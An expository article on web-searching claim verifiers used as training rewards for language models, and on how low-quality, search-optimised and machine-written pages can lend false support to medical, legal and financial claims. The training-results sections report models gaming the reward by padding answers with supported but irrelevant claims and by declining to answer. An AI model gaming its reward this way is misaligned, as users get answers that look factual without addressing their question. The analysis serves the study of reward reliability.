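# Low-quality web content as evidence for medical, legal and financial claims in automated verification

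## How a web-searching verifier turns pages into a training reward

Automated claim verification uses software to check factual statements. The software is usually a language model that uses a search engine to find evidence and judges whether that evidence supports the statement. Researchers first built these verifiers to measure how often language models make false statements, and later began using them in training. The verifier scores a model's answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

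The policy model is the language model being trained. The claim verifier takes one factual statement, gathers evidence and labels the statement supported, contradicted or undecided. The procedure then computes a number for each answer, called the reward, and training pushes the policy model to increase it. No person reads the web pages, so the quality of the reward depends on what the search engine returns.

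That dependence matters most in fields where one particular text or body, the authoritative source, settles a question. A current clinical guideline settles which treatment doctors should try first for a given condition, a statute settles how long a tenant has to contest an eviction, and the tax authority's notice settles how much a saver may pay into a retirement account this year. A weak source is a page that has no accountable expert author or editor, or that only restates other pages. Examples are a supplement shop's blog post on the same condition, an unsigned article on tenants' rights, and a personal-finance explainer that took the contribution limit from another explainer. The explainer may well have the right figure, but if the limit changed in January and the page was not updated, nothing on the page would show that.

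### From an answer to a list of labels

The design goes back to FActScore, a metric that Sewon Min and colleagues built in 2023 to check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with SAFE, which drew its evidence from Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept Google Search but rebuilt the first step, and later work turned this version into a reward.

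The first step splits an answer into claims. FActScore and SAFE extract everything. Song and her co-authors found that SAFE listed "3.2 is a number" as a claim to check and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping statements. VeriScore extracts only what it defines as verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. A language model reads the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context, and writes out the claims it finds, skipping opinion, fiction and advice. Skipping advice is sensible for a general metric, but much of what people want from a medical, legal or financial answer is advice, and the verifier never checks a recommendation that the extractor skips.

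*VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, restates the definition and adds the condition that claims should be verifiable against reliable external sources, such as Wikipedia. VeriScore's search step does not enforce this condition. It sends the exact text of the claim to Google through Serper, a service that passes search results to programs, and takes up to ten results. It keeps the title, snippet and link from each, without opening the page. A snippet from a health ministry therefore arrives in the same form as one from a content farm (a site that mass-produces articles to attract search traffic), and the title and link are the main clues to who published each one.

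A language model then compares the claim with the list of search results. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported if the results support every part of it and contradict none, and as contradicted if some result contradicts at least one part. A claim is inconclusive if the results disagree with one another or if it fits neither definition. Three annotators labelled 320 claims by hand and found 176 supported (55%) and nine contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, 128 because the results did not settle some part of the claim and seven because the results disagreed. Because contradictions were rare, the final metric merges contradicted and inconclusive into one label, "unsupported".

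When a claim fails this check, it is usually because the search results don't address it, and seldom because a page contradicts it. A false claim about a drug interaction or a filing deadline may therefore go uncontradicted in the results, and one snippet from a weak source that repeats it could be enough for the verifier to label it "supported".

### Why the label reads "supported" and not "true"

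The label depends on how a claim compares with at most ten search results, so the check can reject true claims and accept false ones.

Song and colleagues examined the first possibility by reading 80 claims, half verified as supported and half not, along with their search results. They found no direct evidence against the unsupported claims. One was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. Another inconclusive claim, from the hand-labelled set, referred to an unnamed 2019 systematic review of sex differences in the reinforcing effects of nicotine. They concluded that it is hard to tell from search snippets alone whether an unsupported claim is a fabrication, and that some claims need expertise or a more sophisticated search. Many legal claims seem similarly hard to check, since they combine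 a rule, an exception and a date, and a two-line snippet will rarely contain all three.

False support is harder to measure, and the best available audit does not quite measure it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two annotators label 300 claims and compared their judgments with VeriScore's. Where both annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The annotators were instructed to use only the evidence in front of them, and not their own knowledge or a new search, so the 97% shows that the verifier seldom misreads a page in the claim's favour. The audit did not test whether the pages were right.

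The same study also checked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, which gives a rough sense of how much the choice of pages affects the score. For methods that write long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points, and Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Some of that gap must be true detail that Wikipedia leaves out, and some may be false detail that other sites repeat. The results don't show how much of the gap comes from each, but they do show that changing the evidence can move a score more than changing the training method. Amatya and colleagues found this across all the methods they compared.

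### Two ways to compute the reward

A metric needs one more step to become a reward, a formula that turns the labels into a number. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta that first circulated in 2025, use this one:

**R = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·1[the answer beats a reference answer]**

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts from the answer, and F is the number it labels supported. The paper calls F the count of "factual" claims, which is a stronger word than the procedure justifies. The first term is close to the share of claims labeled supported; the added 1 prevents division by zero. The second term rewards detail, with a logarithm so that each further claim adds less than the one before. For the third term, a language model compares the answer with a reference model's, and the bracket equals 1 if the new answer is judged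 better and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of content.

The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, gets 15/21, or about 0.71, from the first term, and 0.81 in total if it also beats the reference answer. If a search-optimised page (one written mainly to rank high in search results) happens to support a sixteenth claim, which is false, the reward rises by 1/21, just under 0.05. Two such claims add about as much as beating the reference. Amatya and colleagues point out that the 1 added to the denominator also makes longer answers earn more at the same rate of support. Three supported claims out of four give 0.60, compared with 0.71 for fifteen out of twenty.

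Chen and colleagues at Meta retrieved evidence with Google Search through Serper, as VeriScore does. Their main text mentions no filter on sources, such as a list of permitted domains or weighting by publisher. Most of their engineering went into speed. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and the labelling in parallel, which made it fast enough to score answers during training. The verifier was Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized open model.

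A second group, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested for contradictions instead. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside eight passages and returns one verdict, without splitting the answer into claims or giving partial credit. The paper defines a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports every statement, but its instructions to the verifier are looser and require full marks for statements that the documents do not mention, so long as the documents do not contradict them.

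The passages come from a store that the researchers fill before training starts. For each training question, they send an existing answer to Google, keep up to ten pages, and drop the question if fewer than three remain. The paper calls this answer the ground truth, but it was presumably also machine-written, since the questions come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. This verifier reads text from the pages themselves, which is an improvement on snippets. The paper describes the stored documents as reliable, but the only check it reports is that each question has at least three.

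The two rewards therefore fail in different places. The table shows what each rule leads to when the authoritative source is missing from the search results.

| What the search returns | Reward that counts support | Reward that penalises contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weak page repeats a false claim | The claim earns credit | The claim costs nothing |
| No page mentions a false claim | The claim counts as unsupported | The claim costs nothing |
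| No page mentions a true claim | The claim counts as unsupported | The claim costs nothing |
| A weak page contradicts a true claim | The claim counts as unsupported | The whole answer earns 0 |

The binary reward is attractive in specialised fields because it does not penalise an answer for a correct statement about an obscure regulation when Google returns nothing on it (third row). But an invented regulation passes just as easily (second row), and a single bad page can cause a correct answer to fail (fourth row).

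### From the reward to a changed model

Both teams use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn rewards into changes in the policy model. The model writes several answers to each question, four in the Meta experiment and eight in the Washington one. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that question's answers. GRPO makes the words of answers with positive advantages more probable and those of answers with negative advantages less probable. A cap limits the size of each adjustment, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The Washington team also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, while the Meta team uses a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this division. For example, if three of eight answers earn 1 and five earn 0, the average is 0.375, so before any division the three have an advantage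 of +0.625 and the five have −0.375. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question don't change the model. A misleading page therefore affects the model only if it changes some answers' rewards relative to others', but the resulting adjustment applies to each whole answer, including sentences that no verifier checked.

### What training on these rewards achieved

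The Meta group trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, none of them specifically about medicine, law or finance. On average, the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 54.4% of comparisons. VeriScore produced both the training reward and the test scores. The group used different verifier models for the two, which guards against inflated scores from a model that has learned one verifier's quirks, but both verifiers took their evidence from Google. If the trained model had learned to repeat popular errors, they would have been counted as improvements. The group acknowledges that it did no human validation, which it attributes to cost.

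Their experiments also show that a model can easily make well-supported claims without answering the question. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, that share rose to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the new answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the reward for detail raised the share to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. Asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The comparison with a reference answer is meant to prevent this.

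Amatya and colleagues doubt that the comparison is strong enough. They rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including Meta's, which they call FactGRPO, and looked for claims that are supported but irrelevant to the question. They found such claims in 36% of the biographies that their FactGRPO model wrote. One answer, about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, combined a disclaimer that the model had no information on him with general remarks on what garden designers do. It earned 0.93 on the factual part of the reward. This answer came from a run without the comparison term, but the term can add at most 0.1, and a second run that included it produced similar results. The 36% needs some care, because the other methods that wrote long answers produced irrelevant claims at least as often. Stronger evidence is that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims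 in an answer. Removing such claims from the count lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions.

More broadly, the study did not fully reproduce any of the five methods. On a common set of tests, with one base model and one verifier, none brought a substantial gain over the untrained model. With FactGRPO, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the original paper had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because the rebuilt version trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the published amount, and adjusted only a small add-on to the model's weights. The authors say that the run tests a tenth of the budget and not the method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with fixed reference answers, accuracy was 41.6% for the untrained model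 and 23.1% after FactGRPO. But it had already dropped to 23.6% after the preparatory stage, in which the model learned from sample answers, so the web-based reward can hardly explain the drop.

The main evidence for the binary reward, which the study did not test, comes from the original work by Chen and colleagues at Washington, who trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model. In long answers, the average share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a version they trained on a VeriScore reward. The model improved mostly by making fewer claims. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. This result is stronger evidence for the present subject because the short questions have fixed answers and are scored without web pages.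 Much of the fall came from answers of "I don't know", which contradict nothing and so earn the full reward. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

An outside comparison is less encouraging. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained several models with both rewards under one setup and scored them with VeriScore's combined measure, which reflects both the number of supported claims in an answer and their share. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training on the VeriScore reward and 65.8 after training on the binary one. Qwen3-4B's score fell slightly with both. Llama-3.1-8B's rose clearly, from 61.5 to 68.0 and 68.1 respectively. The paper was presenting a rival method, so its authors had no particular reason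 to get the most out of these two rewards, and a measure that gives credit for quantity puts a model that has learned to say less at a disadvantage. Still, Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, and this is the same model on which the Washington group had reported its large gains.

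## Why weak pages appear where authoritative sources are missing

Suppose a policy model writes that tenants in a certain state have ten days to answer an eviction notice, when the state's code gives them five. The verifier sends the sentence to Google, which ranks the pages in its index against those words and returns the top ten. If the relevant section of the code isn't in the index, or ranks thirtieth, the verifier still receives ten results, perhaps from two law firms, a property-management company, a forum thread and half a dozen general explainers. Nothing in the list shows that the statute is missing. If one of the pages gives the deadline as ten days, because it is out of date or covers another state, the verifier can label the claim "supported".

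Golebiewski and boyd (2018) point out in *Data Voids*, a report on how people exploit gaps in search results, that ordinary words almost always match something, even if little of it is useful, while a random string of letters will probably return nothing. When the two researchers searched for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results. Most of the first page came from services such as AccuWeather and Yellowpages, which automatically generate a page for every town in the country. The number of results is therefore a poor guide to whether a good source is among them. A verifier that takes ten results looks no further down than most people do, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

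### What keeps the authoritative source out

Much of what doctors and lawyers consult is available only by subscription, including journal articles, clinical reference works and annotated databases of court decisions. Publishers often let search engines index a summary, so a verifier may see part of a systematic review's abstract in a search snippet, or the whole abstract and a login request if it opens the page. The abstract usually gives the main result, but claims about doses or exceptions often depend on the full text, whereas a supplement shop's article on the same question is free to read in full.

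Authoritative sources can also be hard to find because of their format. Many guidelines, judgments and tax notices are PDFs. Search engines index PDFs, but a 150-page guideline appears as one result with a two-line snippet, while an explainer about a single recommendation can put that recommendation in its title. The text of a scanned document can't be searched until software recognises the letters. Some official databases load their text with a script in the reader's browser, and simpler crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may miss it. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, notes that Common Crawl, the largest public archive of web pages, captures little text from pages built this way. Google's crawler does run scripts, so the problem mainly affects verifiers that search an archive.

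Differences in wording may also favor weak pages. A statute requires the defendant to "file a responsive pleading", but the policy model, writing for a tenant, writes "answer the eviction notice", and the verifier searches for the tenant's version. Google has become better at handling such differences. *The enshittification of online search?* (2025) describes how it added machine learning to its ranking, first with RankBrain in 2015 and later with the language model BERT, partly to interpret what searchers mean. But a page written in the searcher's words presumably still has an advantage over one the engine has to interpret.

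Site owners can also ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the parts of the site each may visit, though compliance is voluntary. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, and checked their robots.txt files for 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site named 15.5 AI crawlers, and the average misinformation site named 0.77. In archived copies from September 2023 to May 2025, the share of sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60% among reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% among misinformation sites.

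The difference is much smaller for sites that refuse a crawler outright. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, one of Anthropic's crawlers, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites refused both ClaudeBot and a second Anthropic crawler. So the large gap matters only for crawlers that obey robots.txt. The researchers did not test whether crawlers obey it, but they cite earlier work that found the major ones generally do.

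How much this affects a verifier depends on who collected the pages. A site that blocks Google-Extended, the name Google uses for AI purposes, stays in Google Search, so its pages still reach a verifier that reads Google's snippets. A verifier that downloads pages under an AI company's name, or searches an index built by such a company, may get the misinformation site but not the newspaper. The study covers news sites, many of which object to AI companies using their articles. Hospitals, courts and tax authorities have less reason to object, so the 60% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

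### Questions that no authority has answered

Sometimes no authoritative source exists. A regulator may not have ruled on a new kind of investment, or no trial may have tested a supplement alongside a particular drug. Golebiewski, who worked at Microsoft, coined the term "data void" in May 2018 for searches that return few or no results. Golebiewski and boyd wrote their report to show how manipulators use these gaps. Their definition also includes search terms that return plenty of pages, but deeply problematic ones.

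Unreliable claims can fill a void in search results within hours. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for before. People on Twitter and Reddit began linking the town, and then the gunman's name, to Antifa. A Newsweek headline attributed the accusation to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution, leaving only the statement that Antifa was responsible for the murders. A verifier that reads only titles and snippets could easily count the shortened headline as support for the claim.

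The same thing probably happens more slowly in medicine, law and finance. After a tax rule changes, a commercial site can publish an article the same afternoon, but the tax authority takes longer to publish guidance that a layperson's search will find.

False claims are especially hard to check because specialists seldom write pages to deny things that no specialist believes. Golebiewski and boyd report, for example, that almost nobody outside white-supremacist communities made websites using the phrase "black on white crime", so those communities supplied the search results until the 2015 Charleston murders brought news coverage. A verifier that searches for a false medical claim word for word may have a similar problem, since the pages with the closest wording could be the ones that make the claim. Golebiewski and boyd argue that if such pages are removed, new ones will take their place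 unless someone publishes something better.

### Who pays for the pages that fill the gap

Most of these pages exist because someone earns money from their visitors. Many sites use affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader follows the link and buys something. As Fortune (2024) explains, a site full of such links can be very profitable if it reaches the top of Google's results. A personal-finance site can earn commission on credit cards and brokerage accounts. A law firm that publishes an article on eviction hopes that some readers will become clients, and a health site may sell advertising or its own supplements. Forums get their text free from users and sell advertising beside it. These businesses can profit from a page without keeping it accurate. Checking a contribution limit costs money, and a page that gives last year's limit can bring in as many visitors as one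 that gives this year's.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the work of getting pages to rank high, and Fortune put its value at $76 billion in 2023. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a study in which 58% of more than 250,000 search results were certainly optimised. Optimised pages are not necessarily weak sources, since a hospital that gives its pages clear titles is also optimising them.

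In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" between August 2022 and September 2023. The results came from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Startpage and 42% of those from Bing, but only 2.35% of ClueWeb22, a large collection of popular web pages.

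The last comparison exaggerates the effect, because most pages in ClueWeb22 aren't product reviews and have no reason to carry affiliate links. A fairer comparison is with ChatNoir, a research search engine that mostly matches words and ignores many of the signals that optimisers work on. For the same queries, 18% of its results had affiliate links. It also found fewer reviews, so optimisation may not fully explain even the gap between 18% and 29%.

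Among the commercial results, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and tended to be longer, more repetitive and easier to read. These averages don't predict where an individual page will rank, but they suggest that a verifier shouldn't treat a high rank as a sign of expertise. Bevendorff and colleagues mention a user study of medical websites in which readers saw less expertise in the more heavily optimised pages.

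Google's ranking updates helped, and several spam sites vanished after them, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. As of 2023, the researchers described a constant struggle that neither side was winning. Product reviews are an extreme case because there is always something to sell. A search for "best savings account" is similar. A question about the time limit for an appeal offers less to sell, although a law firm may still pay for the article.

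Search results also change over time. For the queries tracked in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), on average only 35.7% of the addresses that Google returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. A verifier could therefore reach different verdicts on the same claim a few months apart, even if the facts had not changed. The Washington team's store of documents, described earlier, avoids this variation during training but keeps any errors the documents contained when they were collected.

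### How much of the web is machine-written

Language models have made filler pages much cheaper to produce. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and colleagues looked for sites whose text comes mostly from a model with little human input. These sites were more likely than others to sell goods or services and less likely to try to bring readers back, for example with subscriptions. They appeared to depend on one-off visits, which a high search ranking provides.

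In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the newest estimate of how much of the web contains text written or edited by AI. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected statistically for the software's errors. By August 2026, about 24% of all pages with enough text to test contained such text, as did 32.8% of those only in English. The overall share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

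Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower figure. In a sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Both studies used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector, but Pew reported the share the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English, adjusted for missed cases and left out very short pages. These choices may explain some of the gap, but a threefold difference is large, and neither figure should be treated as exact.

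The shares are higher for newly published text. Pew found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* put the machine-written share of new English-language articles at 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, roughly where it had been for a year. Graphite, a marketing agency that sells help with search traffic, also says that such articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT.

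In 2025, He and colleagues ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two thirds of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20 results. They consider these figures lower bounds because the free detectors they used miss text from the newest models.

When a commercial page replaces an official one, the text is more likely to be machine-written or machine-edited. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with 5.8% of .gov pages. Search results aren't a random sample of either group, and search engines tend to favour sites that many others link to, where the share is lower (11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected). That preference helps with common questions, but for an obscure claim, the only matching pages may be on sites that hardly anyone links to. None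 of these percentages measures error, because a model may write an accurate page.

### Audits of public search tools as indirect evidence

Most of the measurements in the following sections come from generative search engines, which answer in prose and cite web pages. Anyone can query ChatGPT or Copilot and record the citations, but a verifier's searches happen inside a training run that outsiders can't observe. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) judged about 16% of the sources cited by four generative search engines to be machine-written. This is evidence about the pages a verifier is likely to encounter, but it doesn't show how many of the verifier's verdicts are wrong.

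Evidence about public search tools also applies to automated verifiers because both draw on similar indexes and ranking signals. VeriScore and Meta's training system both search Google, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work alongside its ordinary ranking system. None of these systems can find a guideline that no search engine has indexed, and a page that optimisers have pushed up Google's rankings can reach any of them.

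People ask questions, however, while VeriScore searches for a finished statement, which may favour pages that repeat it. The tools may also select sources differently. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the domains cited in the Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Of the cited domains, 29.8% did not appear on that first page. A verifier that uses the ordinary results doesn't benefit from this selection, so audits of AI Overviews may make its evidence look better than it is. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work using a coarser measure of credibility found the opposite, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

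The number of pages also matters. An audit counts the sources that an engine chose to cite, while VeriScore passes up to ten search results to the model that judges the claim. A longer list is more likely to include an authoritative source, but also more likely to include a page that agrees with a false claim.

Google may not show programs the same results as people. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that Google has served altered pages to suspected rank trackers since September 2026. Rank trackers are services that search automatically to record where their clients' sites appear. Social and forum sites replaced the tracked sites on an estimated 5% to 20% of pages, depending on the service. A verifier that gets Google's results through an intermediary might look like a rank tracker. If Google treats it as one, the verifier will receive more forum pages than a person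 searching for the same claim.

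## Medical claims checked against health sites, videos and forums

The evidence on medical claims comes from researchers checking the citations and answers of public search tools. Dietary supplements are hard for these tools because trial results often conflict and anyone selling a supplement can publish a page about it.

### Copilot on thirty supplements

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tokyo tested Microsoft's Copilot, originally called Bing Chat, on questions about supplements. They asked whether each of Japan's 30 best-selling supplements, such as vitamin C, garlic and royal jelly, works for each of six conditions: cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. They asked these 180 questions in Japanese, once in each of Copilot's three modes (creative, balanced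 and precise). The 540 answers contained 3,081 links. Two physicians used reports from Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition to class each supplement as effective, ineffective or uncertain for each condition, then classed Copilot's answers in the same way.

The physicians found only three of the 180 pairs effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot called the supplement effective in 29.4% of its answers in creative mode, 47.8% in balanced mode and 45.0% in precise mode. Its answers matched the physicians' assessment 36.1%, 31.7% and 31.7% of the time, respectively. Picking one of the three labels at random would match about 33% of the time.

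Most of the errors favoured the supplements. With three effective pairs and three modes, at most nine "effective" answers could have been correct, but there were 220. So at least 211 of the 361 wrong answers claimed a benefit that the physicians had not found.

Liu and colleagues classed 72.7% of the links as unverified. The largest group, 61.4% of all links, led to what they call unregulated medical knowledge websites, such as blogs and personal articles. Research sites made up 7.3%, hospitals and clinics 4.0%, and government sites 1.5%. Some of the sorting is debatable. They counted food and medicine manufacturers (7.8%) as verified sources, although a company that makes a supplement has an obvious interest in the answer. Moving manufacturers to the unverified group would raise its share to 80.5%. However, the unverified group also includes the 7.7% of links that led only to Bing search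 pages, which are not really sources.

Answers about constipation were the least accurate, at 19%, and had the highest share of links to unregulated sites, at 69.7%. Answers about cancer were the most accurate, at 49%, and 54.5% of their links went to unregulated sites. Liu and colleagues suggest that medical bodies have published clear statements about supplements and cancer, and that sellers in Japan rarely advertise supplements as cancer treatments. But answers about high blood pressure were right only 24% of the time, even though a significantly smaller share of their links went to unregulated sites than for constipation. A comparison of six conditions can't establish that the pages caused the errors.

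The researchers' reading of the answers provides more direct evidence. They report that Copilot mostly repeated the content of the cited pages without assessing it. Only about one answer in ten cited a page that did not support the claim beside it (the paper gives 54 answers in one place and 52 in another). Even if all 54 were wrong by the physicians' standard, at least 307 other wrong answers matched the pages they cited. A verifier using the same pages would probably have labelled many of those claims "supported".

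The wording of Copilot's answers could make this worse. Copilot tended to state benefits without qualification, but when the evidence was negative, it often added that the supplement might still have potential or indirect benefits, a claim so vague that almost any sales page would support it.

The paper came out in October 2025, but its data date from July to September 2023, when Copilot ran on GPT-4. The 33% reflects how a model of that period handled Japanese supplement pages without guidance on which ones to trust. Microsoft has since merged the three modes and replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so the figure shouldn't be read as Copilot's accuracy today.

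### What newer assistants cite

Newer assistants cite better pages, at least for claims that fact-checkers have already checked. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) selected 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 of them about health, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about each one in six wordings. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check. On health claims, the average share of credible sources was 82.4% for GPT-4o, 77.3% for GPT-5, 91.8% for Perplexity and 90.3% for Qwen Chat. The average share of low-credibility sources never exceeded 1.3%.

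These figures probably make the assistants look better than they should. Media Bias/Fact Check rates about 8,000 domains, and the researchers left unrated domains out of the calculation. A supplement shop or a small clinic's blog is unlikely to have a rating, so the pages of most concern here may not have counted. The claims were also unusually easy to check because fact-checkers had already written rebuttals, which few medical statements in an ordinary answer have. Fact-checking sites supplied between 16% and 35% of each assistant's citations.

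Half of the wordings were written as if by a user who believed the claim and wanted it confirmed. Across all topics, GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources was higher with these wordings (2.7%, up from 1.8%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The effect is worth testing on a larger scale because VeriScore also searches for the claim as if it were true.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, rated individual references instead of domains. On 20 August 2025, these three British clinicians asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery, with and without a request for references. They scored the 1,249 references they received from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average score, 2.39. Health portals, news sites and blogs made up 54% of its references, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. ChatGPT-5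 Think, which spends longer on a question, averaged 4.49 and took 47% of its references from journals.

Both versions came from the same company and answered the same questions on the same day, so the journal articles were available to both, and the difference came from how each version searched and selected. Vykopal and colleagues found a similar difference within GPT-5. The credible share on health claims was 95.2% when it switched to its thinking mode and 74.9% when it didn't, although it switched in only 58 of 600 conversations across all topics. A laboratory that builds a verifier can also choose more thorough searching, but this takes time, and training requires quick verdicts.

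The sources also varied by topic. The two cancer questions drew more journal articles and pages from professional societies, while a question about weight-loss surgery drew more health portals. Sidhu and colleagues think this may reflect the amount of commercial writing about weight-loss surgery. The difference fits the Tokyo finding that cancer was the safest topic.

Some chatbots also invented references, at a rate of 34% for Grok 3 and 25% for DeepSeek's DeepThink mode, though five of the nine invented none. A verifier that takes its links straight from a search engine doesn't have this problem. Newer models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek have replaced most of those in the two studies.

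### Videos and forum threads

The largest count of health citations comes from SE Ranking, a company with an interest in the subject. It sells search-optimisation tools, including one that tracks which sites appear in Google's AI Overviews, and advertises them in its report. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) describes 50,807 German-language health searches that the company ran from Berlin in December 2025. YouTube was the most-cited domain, with 4.43% of the 465,823 citations in the Overviews, ahead of the public broadcaster NDR (3.04%) and the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work (2.08%). YouTube ranked eleventh in the ordinary search results.

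Deda classes 34.45% of the citations as coming from more reliable types of source, including online pharmacies and health insurers. She puts government bodies and academic journals together at about 1%, which looks too low. Her other numbers imply that gesundheitsinformation.de, which she describes as the government's official health portal, received about 1.3% of all citations, more than three times the 0.39% she gives for all German government institutions. She presumably counted the portal among "trusted health information providers", a category that includes sites connected with government. The YouTube count doesn't depend on this sorting, so it is easier to trust.

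Google disputed what the count means, telling the Guardian that AI Overviews look for high-quality content in any format and that health authorities and licensed professionals publish on YouTube, according to eWeek's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. Particle.news' *Study Says YouTube Leads Sources in Google’s AI Health Summaries* reports that Google also pointed out that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels. That figure comes from SE Ranking's own report, which gives 24 of 25 and adds that these videos account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and nobody has published a breakdown of the other links.

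Xu and colleagues found the opposite balance when they audited Google's AI Overviews for American searches in March and April 2026. Platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit made up 10.7% of the health citations in Overviews but 26.7% of the links on the first page of results. Their sample had only 74 health Overviews. Deda also left out the video boxes that Google inserts among its results, while Xu and colleagues included all links on the page. A verifier therefore gets the extra videos and threads only if its search service passes on those parts of the results page.

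A video is poor evidence for a system that reads text. VeriScore would receive only its title and a line or two of description, and many health videos are titled with a question or a promise. The claims made in the videos and threads are still unknown, because Xu and colleagues did not read pages on these platforms and the newest audit of health Overviews leaves out videos and most forum threads.

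### When the cited page agrees and the answer is still wrong

Xu and colleagues also checked 98,020 claims in the Overviews against the pages cited for them. They found 11.0% unsupported: the cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Health claims were supported more often than those on any other topic, at 94.8%. But neither this check nor the audit of VeriScore tested whether the pages themselves were right.

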